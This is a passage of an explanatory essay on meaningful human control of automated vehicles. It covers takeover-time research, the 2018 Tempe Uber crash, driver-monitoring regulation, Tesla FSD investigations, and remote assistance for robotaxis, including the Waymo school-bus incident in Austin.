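*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the best-known account of what more is needed. The phrase "meaningful human control" arose in the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that people should keep such control but nobody had defined it. The paper argues that a person's presence is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects the outcome but lacks the information to judge it. Others have the information but cannot react properly in the circumstances, or misjudge what the machine can do.

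They propose two necessary conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on, including when those facts change. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background. It answered correctly until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Similarly, a car that stops only for people on marked crossings appears to protect pedestrians, but it won't stop for someone crossing elsewhere.

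The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may hold them responsible for what it does. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver is incapable at the moment of the crash but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know the machine's limits but leave responsibility to its users, and the users accept responsibility but overestimate the machine, nobody meets the condition.

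To satisfy tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say, an automated car should follow all the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not necessarily one driver's personal reading of them. In later work on automated driving, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ordered reasons by how directly they bear on behaviour. An intention to brake now is close to the action, a plan to be home by six is further away, and society's interest in safe roads is further still. A supervised car whose brake pedal always works can respond perfectly to the driver's intention to brake and still fail society's interest in safe roads by driving through a red light.

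Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for psychological research into whether drivers are able and motivated to do what designers expect of them. If they aren't, the car may still be under meaningful human control, but only if someone else, such as an engineer or a remote supervisor, meets the tracing condition.

Meeting the two conditions doesn't guarantee safety. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. By the same reasoning, a driver who uses a car knowing that it misses red lights has meaningful control over the car.

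### The difficulty of measuring control

A common objection is that nobody can tell whether a particular car meets these definitions. Tracking requires "sufficient" responsiveness to the "relevant" reasons, and people may disagree about both. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) also finds an ambiguity in the account that has to be resolved before designers can apply it.

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the account more practical in 2023 by proposing four properties to design for. In the case of a car, they amount to the following:

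- The designers state in which morally significant situations the car may operate.
- The driver and the software have compatible pictures of the road and of each other's abilities.
- The driver's responsibility is in proportion to the driver's ability and authority to control the car.
- Each action of the software has a clear link to a person who knows that they are responsible for it.

The third property suggests a measurement, though these are still not measurements themselves. Researchers can measure how long a car gives its driver to prevent a crash and how long most drivers need. If the car gives four seconds and most drivers need eight, the driver's responsibility exceeds the driver's ability.

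### The ironies of automation

Research on industrial plants gave reason to expect trouble long before such cars existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined plants where automatic controllers did the routine work and left abnormal conditions to a human operator. Its first irony, as restated in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), is that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

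Bainbridge, a psychologist, saw two difficulties for that operator. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may have become an inexperienced one. Takeovers also need more skill than routine work, because they happen when something unusual has gone wrong. The most successful systems, which rarely need help, might therefore require the most spending on training. Bainbridge also cited laboratory studies in which even motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happened.

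Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 km, its owner drives 15,000 km a year, and the owner fails to correct one mistake in 100. The car then makes 15 mistakes a year, and one goes uncorrected about every seven years. An update cuts mistakes to one every 10,000 km, so the owner has to step in only once or twice a year. If this lack of practice makes the owner miss one mistake in ten, uncorrected mistakes are as frequent as before. The update makes the car safer only if the owner's miss rate rises by a smaller factor than the car's mistake rate falls.

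Bainbridge gives no figure for that decline. It may be possible to slow the decline, for instance by having drivers share the steering with the machine through forces on the wheel, as Abbink and colleagues hoped.

### Two seconds to touch the controls

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments on how quickly people take back control. The 4,556 participants had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. The paper defines takeover time as the interval from the alert, or from a visible event that called for action, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

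The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Level 2 drivers took 2.14 seconds on average, compared with 2.80 seconds at higher levels. These are the differences that Zhang and colleagues found when the same experiment compared two conditions:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
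| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound instead of by sight alone | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each. Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time to take over, so a slow response may be a careful one. The improvement at the second takeover suggests that practice helps, as Bainbridge would expect. Drivers may therefore be slower on the road than in the experiments, because in most experiments they took over repeatedly within a short period, whereas a car's owner may go months without having to.

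Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, whom averages describe poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was typically about 1.12 times the median. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, as reaction times often do, this ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds imply that about one takeover in 100 takes longer than 7.4 seconds and one in 1,000 longer than 10.7 seconds. The true figures are probably worse, because the averages leave out people who never reacted.

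The data are also sparsest for the conditions most relevant to Level 2 drivers. Of the 520 averages, only 62 came from Level 2 conditions and 34 from conditions in which the car gave no takeover request. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with a 64.7 percent reduction in takeover time. But a car can give an alert only if its software detects the need for a takeover. If the software misclassifies a lorry as sky, as happened in a fatal crash in 2016, the driver has to notice the danger without an alert.

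### Fifteen seconds to check the mirror

A driver whose hands are back on the wheel may still not know what is happening on the road. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed several stages of taking over in a driving simulator study with 60 people. Some drove manually, some supervised the automation, and others read or played Tetris on a tablet until the car asked them to take over. The table gives the time by which 90 percent of the Tetris players had completed each stage, and the distance a car covers in that time at 120 km/h, the speed in the experiment.

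| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the road | 3–4 s | 100–133 m |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s | 200–233 m |
| Switch off the automation | 7–8 s | 233–267 m |
| First glance at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s | 400–500 m |

These times are longer than Zhang's average mainly because they describe the slower drivers in a heavily distracted group. About 90 percent of the drivers who had been supervising the car had their hands on the wheel within 2.5 seconds. But even this group, after only about five minutes of automated driving, reacted later than the manual drivers.

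Automation accounts for at most five of the 12 to 15 seconds in the last row. Kuehn and colleagues used the glances as a sign that drivers were aware of the traffic, but people who had been driving manually didn't check immediately either. The delay from automation didn't clearly lead to worse driving. Drivers taking over from automation braked for a hazard no later than the manual group, and had collisions and other critical situations about as often. But some participants didn't take over within ten seconds, and the simulated car had to stop by itself.

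In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched animated motorway scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and said which were faster or slower than their own. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving noticeably once the scenes lasted between 7 and 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who steers into the next lane after two seconds may therefore know that a car is there but not how fast it is approaching.

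People in that experiment only had to watch. They had no tablet to put down or car to control. But drivers don't need a complete map of the traffic to brake for an obstacle. Lu and colleagues also describe a simulator study by Samuel and colleagues in which drivers needed at least eight seconds' notice to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along.

Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues report in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that people respond faster on real roads than in simulators, but that their attention to the road ahead can still take at least 15 seconds to return to normal. In their own study, eight Dutch driving assessors sat in a car that appeared to drive itself in traffic jams, while a hidden person drove. The assessors took control 43 times without any request from the car. They were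 experts who had been told to monitor the system, so the study shows that good supervision is possible for an hour or so, but not that ordinary owners will provide it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes and the automated system was on.

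The operator was looking down at a phone near the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB found that she looked back at the road about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h). At that speed, a car travels 17 m in one second and about 35 cm in 0.02 seconds.

The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), the software didn't recognise her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and its braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision. Uber relied on the operator to do that. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched off while Uber's system was driving, as ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle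 crash* (2019) reports.

The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe. The takeover experiments support this. A supervising driver can usually have hands on the wheel within 2.5 seconds, and braking to a stop from 63 km/h at 7 m/s² takes another 2.5 seconds. That leaves about half a second to spare, although a person might not have seen Herzberg in the dark as early as the sensors did.

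The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by an organisation that "did not make safety the top priority", according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

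The car failed the tracking condition because a pedestrian's life matters equally on and off a crosswalk, and the software did not respond accordingly. Whether it met the tracing condition is harder to judge. Uber's engineers were in a position to know that the car would not brake in an emergency, and the operator to know that watching the road was her job. But the company counted on the operator to make up for the software's limits, and the operator behaved as if the software could manage alone. This resembles the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had described in a paper published less than three weeks before the crash.

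### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having had only limited control, which similarly protects the technology's reputation. An Observer column, *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the Tempe operator, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner.

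The legal outcome fits the description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The crash fits the idea of a moral crumple zone less well. The operator had a working brake pedal, a clear instruction to watch the road and probably enough time to act, so she was not just a bystander. But Uber had put one person in a job that people are known to do badly, and had disabled the Volvo's protection against a lapse. It is reasonable to blame the operator for looking at the phone and Uber for making that lapse so likely to be fatal. The moral crumple zone is still a useful warning against blaming only the operator, which an investigation can easily do when a person was legally in charge.

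### Rules for drivers who supervise

Regulators have responded mainly by requiring cars to monitor their drivers. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in places that apply the UN's vehicle rules, including the European Union. The driver stays responsible, but the car must check that the driver remains engaged, for example from hand position and gaze, and give increasingly strong warnings if not. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop safely. Manufacturers may not describe the system in ways that mislead customers about its abilities, which supports the understanding that tracing requires.

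The European Union also requires new cars to warn distracted drivers, whether or not any automation is on. Above 50 km/h, the warning comes after the driver has looked away for about 3.5 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels 117 m in that time.

A separate regulation, No. 157, applies to Level 3 lane-keeping systems. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment allows some to drive at up to 130 km/h. The driver has ten seconds to respond to a takeover request, according to *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on a British government website. Ten seconds is enough for nearly everyone to touch the controls, but it is in the middle of the range of times when Lu's participants were still working out where the other cars were.

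This kind of monitoring would very likely have detected the phone use in Tempe. It can't detect that a driver facing the road is thinking about something else, or that a driver who sees a red light assumes the car will stop.

The United States has no equivalent approval process for Level 2 systems. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects afterwards. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which requires supervision despite its name. NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people (Xinhua, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). In six crashes, the car had entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A year earlier, NHTSA had begun investigating about 2.4 million Teslas with FSD after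 four collisions in poor visibility.

In June 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver had told sheriff's deputies that an automated driving assistance system was in use, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). In October, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reported that a man had died in a crash and that Tesla's own data listed the assistance as engaged. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described further federal records, which are partly redacted.

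NHTSA's reporting rules cover any crash in which the assistance was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, so "engaged" doesn't mean that the software caused the crash. The driver may already have taken over. The red-light crashes are stronger evidence against supervision, because the danger was in plain view and the driver didn't prevent the crash. But nobody files a report when a driver brakes in time, so we can't tell from these cases what share of the software's mistakes drivers catch.

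### Whether supervised cars reduce the total risk

Defenders of supervised systems reply that imperfect supervision can still save lives. Suppose people driving alone crash once every million kilometres, and the software would crash once every 100,000 km without a driver. If a supervising driver prevents 95 percent of those crashes, the two together crash once every two million kilometres, which is half the human rate. If the driver prevents only 85 percent, they crash once every 667,000 km, which is more often than people driving alone. With these numbers, the system improves safety only if drivers prevent more than 90 percent of the software's potential crashes.

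The figures most favourable to this argument come from Tesla, which has long reported that cars using its assistance travel several times as far between crashes as the average American car. The comparison is weak because Tesla's cars are newer than average and have other safety equipment, their owners choose when to turn the assistance on, and the company counts crashes differently from the national statistics. Any of these could produce a large difference even if the supervised system prevented no crashes.

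After closer comparisons, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that it had found no convincing evidence that Level 2 systems prevent crashes beyond those that automatic emergency braking and similar features already prevent. The study covered older and simpler systems than those of 2026, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from newer ones. It does suggest that drivers can get the benefits of automatic braking without having to supervise the car's driving.

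Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so about 250 million miles without a death would be good evidence of a lower rate. Teslas have driven billions of miles with FSD on, so there is enough driving to study. But outsiders lack the details needed for a fair comparison, such as how many of those miles were on each type of road and what happened in the seconds before each crash.

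### How to test a supervisor

A manufacturer could settle the question of total risk with a randomised trial, turning the system on for some new owners, leaving it off for others, and counting every crash in both groups, including those during manual driving. The count would therefore also reflect any loss of driving skill. If serious crashes occur once every million kilometres and each car covers 15,000 km a year, detecting a 20 percent reduction with the usual 80 percent probability would take about 24,000 cars in each group for one year. Each group would be less than 2 percent of the number of cars in NHTSA's investigation.

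Even a clear reduction would not prove that drivers supervise well, because better software could produce it even if drivers did very little. To test supervision, researchers would have to make the car fail without warning on a closed track, after people had used it for months. They should include drivers who never reacted in the results, and record whether the others chose a safe manoeuvre. If drivers prevented a crash in all of 300 such failures, researchers could be 95 percent confident that the true success rate was at least 99 percent.

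## Remote operators of driverless vehicles

Companies that run driverless taxis employ people who can help the cars from offices hundreds or thousands of miles away. People disagree about whether these workers control the cars. The companies say their staff only give advice. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, who questioned seven companies in 2026, argues that a car that often needs such advice is less autonomous than its maker claims.

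The answer depends partly on what the remote operator can do. In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes, as in direct teleoperation of a robot arm. In remote assistance, the operator supplies information or advice and the car's software does the driving. The software uses the advice as evidence, roughly as hindsight optimisation uses a push on the joystick. But an operator who tells a hesitating car that the lane ahead is open may still have decided where it goes next.

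### One request for help

Requests for help usually come from the vehicle. Interiano (2026) told Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that one of Aurora's driverless trucks may contact a specialist when it meets an unusual road closure. The truck follows the specialist's suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it makes a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

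Waymo's letter to Markey describes the process in more detail. When one of its robotaxis meets an ambiguous situation, the software sends a question, sometimes even if it could confidently proceed. A dispatching system assigns the question to an available agent with the right certification. The agent looks at the scene and replies with a fact or a suggested path, on average within "a matter of seconds". The car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime and usually resolves the question before the agent replies. If it hasn't, the software accepts or rejects the advice. The agent's next request may come from a different car.

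In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space. The agent then proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

This arrangement spares agents the long, uneventful watching that Bainbridge warned about. However, they see each scene only briefly, without having seen what led up to it, so they may lack the understanding of the traffic that Lu's participants took several seconds to form.

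### What seven companies disclosed

The table combines the companies' letters with the summary of their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The distances show how far a car at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) moves in the time the signals take to travel in both directions, excluding any other delay.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Distance during a round trip | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
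|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | – | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 2.7–3.8 m | No |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | 5.1 m | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 5.4 m | No |
| Tesla | Not given | – | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | 4.0 m | Only with a 2 mph tool, unused outside training |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | 6.7 m | No |
| Zoox | Only a worst case, 333 ms | – | No |

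For remote assistance, the agent's thinking time matters more than these delays. At 30 mph, a car travels 67 m in the five seconds an agent might need to read and answer a question, ten times as far as it travels during the delay from Waymo's overseas connection. A moving car therefore can't rely on remote advice to avoid a collision, and the companies say theirs don't.

Delay is a bigger problem for remote driving, because every steering correction arrives late. Markey's office cites research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay as short as 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Delay-aware blending could compensate for part of the delay, but the companies' main precaution is low speed. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 m in 300 milliseconds.

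In its letter, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. When the operator takes over, the car must be travelling at no more than 2 mph (or be stationary, according to another part of the letter), and its software must grant access. Tesla's staff can also nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its route and restart its systems. While steering, they control the car as a driver would, but the software limits its speed and acceleration.

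Waymo's tool is more restricted. It lets a specially trained agent in the United States prompt a stopped car to move slowly from a lane of a high-speed road onto the shoulder, with the steering at fixed angles.

Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. The other companies require a US licence, except that Motional employs a few people who can't get one because of a physical disability. Markey's office considers the overseas work a risk to safety and cybersecurity. Waymo replies that it trains these agents in the road rules of the places where its cars drive, and that only staff in the United States handle complex events such as collisions.

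Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's shifts last under eight hours and include a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often people intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, May Mobility said they could mislead because companies measure them differently, and Tesla skipped the question. Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen "materially", but gave no numbers.

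Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent in 2026. These shares alone don't show how much the total number of interactions per mile changed. The total fell by almost 90 percent if other kinds of request stayed equally common per mile, but hardly changed if they became nine times as common.

### Forty-three cars per agent

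Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit on how much its agents can do. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per agent. Many of those cars were parked or charging. The fleet drove just over four million miles a week, so at an average speed of 20 mph about 1,200 cars would have been moving at once, or 17 per agent.

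Waymo's remote agents can't have been secretly driving its fleet, because there were too few of them. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars gave about 400,000 rides a week, which leaves at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time per ride. Each ride accounted for about ten miles of driving, including the miles without a passenger, which would take half an hour at 20 mph. Agents could have attended to the cars for at most about 6 percent of their driving time.

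But 1.8 minutes is enough for ten requests of ten seconds each. The real number of requests is probably much lower, because agents also wait for requests and do other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean. The staffing figures are consistent with a car needing help on every ride or only once a week.

Averages also don't show what happens when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. They could treat these as four-way stops, but some asked for confirmation first. Waymo later said that the surge of requests created a backlog and that the delayed answers added to the congestion. Zoox says it makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are overloaded. Even if the cars can stop safely without human help, a company still needs people to keep its service running.

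### A wrong answer about a school bus

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, described in the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), casts doubt on that claim. The report doesn't yet give a probable cause.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles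 passed the bus in total, and there was no crash.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The lack of a US licence is a less likely explanation because the agent was in the US, and Waymo's exception for foreign licences covers its staff abroad. Outdated images are also a doubtful explanation because the car was stationary and the stop arms were still extended when it moved off. The agent's "No" remains unexplained.

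The incident suggests that software can reject a mistaken instruction only when it has its own evidence of the mistake. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. In Austin, the car depended on its remote operator for the fact that determined whether driving on was legal. A safety filter with a wrong model of the road has the same weakness.

Suppose the software estimated an 80 percent chance that the bus's signals were active, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "No" would lower the estimate to about 8 percent. That is still a high risk beside children boarding a bus, when waiting would take perhaps half a minute. If a second agent also answered "No", the estimate would fall to about 0.2 percent. This assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, which they might not be if both agents saw the same unclear picture.

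The incident shows that the companies' assurance is too strong and that an agent can determine what a car does without touching its controls, though one incident can't show how often cars follow bad advice. Yet the agent had only one question to answer, and Waymo had decided how the car would use the answer. Waymo says that it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. That may be sensible, but if Waymo did nothing else, the agent would become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

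In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because their software might let them stop for a school bus and then drive past it. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing the repair in November 2026, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). It isn't clear how many of the other cars had also received a wrong answer from an agent.

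Remote staff can't respond quickly enough to prevent some crashes, as an incident in Santa Monica, California, showed eleven days after the one in Austin. A nine-year-old ran into the road from between stopped vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Only the software could have prevented the crash, because at 17 mph the car would have travelled 2.3 m during a typical round trip of the signal, even before adding the time a person takes to react.

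### Delivery robots on the pavement

Companies that run delivery robots publish more about human help, although their figures are also incomplete. In Seoul, Woowa Brothers has used robots to deliver groceries since February 2025. Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, reports that, by the company's own count, the robots covered 99.2 percent of their distance without intervention. Interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their original level, and one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots instead of two or three. Woowa attributes the improvement partly to giving operators a task only when a robot needs help, instead of having them watch every robot continuously.

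The number of interventions can't be calculated from the share of distance the robots drive by themselves. They drive about 7,000 km a month by themselves, so the remaining 0.8 percent is about 56 km. That could be 280 interventions of 200 m each or 2,800 of 20 m. An operator who frees a robot stuck at a kerb may add almost nothing to that distance, however long it takes.

One operator can also supervise 20 robots more easily because few of them move at once. A fleet of 20 robots that works 14 hours a day and covers 7,000 km a month averages less than 1 km per robot per hour. If the robots move at a walking pace of 5 km/h, only three or four are moving at any moment, and the rest are loading, waiting or charging.

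Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, says that remote staff still steer the robots through every crosswalk, but nothing in Lee's report supports this. Rojas also says the American company Serve Robotics announced that new navigation software had reduced interventions by a third. Neither company's published results include interventions per kilometre, so they don't show which robots need more help.

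Bystanders also help. Rojas reports that researchers who studied online videos of delivery robots saw seven pedestrians push one that was stuck. A company that counts only remote interventions would miss this help.

Mistakes and delays in remote control are less dangerous with a delivery robot than with a car. Woowa's newest model weighs less than 100 kg and has a top speed of 15 km/h (Ko, 2026, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*). A delivery robot can usually stop and wait for its operator to respond, though it may block the pavement for someone in a wheelchair.

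### Rules for people who are not in the vehicle

Markey's office found no US federal standards for remote assistance. A voluntary industry guide from 2023 allows remote assistants to give information and advice but not to drive. In 2025 Waymo had an outside company, TÜV SÜD, audit its programme against the guide.

Some companies face binding rules. California sets training requirements for remote staff, and Nuro says that the state's motor vehicle department reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxi from federal vehicle rules on the condition that the company meet training and reporting requirements. The exemption expressly allows remote guidance. NHTSA's November 2026 review of Waymo concerns the software repair, so it doesn't set a general standard for remote staff.

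Germany has national rules for both remote assistance and remote driving. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate it remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and, if it would endanger people, refuse it and bring itself to a safe state. The American companies say their vehicles already do this. The requirement might not have prevented the Austin incident, though, because the car's sensors may have detected nobody in its path.

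A separate German regulation has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, as a five-year trial. Companies need approval for the vehicle and its operating area. The remote driver has the same duties as a driver in the vehicle, so responsibility for the driving is much clearer than when a person only answers a question.

### The numbers that are missing

Regulators could find out how much these vehicles depend on people by requiring every company to report the same few figures:

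- requests per 1,000 miles, with a separate count of those the vehicle resolved before anyone answered
- the share of human answers that changed what the vehicle did
- the time staff spent helping per hour of driving, on average and in the busiest hour
- the number of times a person moved the vehicle directly, and how far
- the slowest 1 percent of response times, and how many vehicles were blocking traffic while they waited

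Common definitions would resolve May Mobility's objection that the numbers aren't comparable. Waymo's concern about trade secrets is harder to dismiss, because a detailed breakdown by city and situation could show competitors where its software is weak. Fleet-wide totals would reveal much less, and an auditor could check them without publishing the underlying records.

To show whether vehicles reject bad advice, companies would have to report how many wrong answers their staff gave and how many of those the software refused. Even complete figures on requests wouldn't show this. Mistakes may be too rare in normal service to give a reliable rate, but Waymo already trains its agents on recordings of real events. It could replay those recordings to the driving software in simulation with deliberately wrong answers, including a "No" about a school bus with its stop arms out, and publish how often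 the simulated car drives on.
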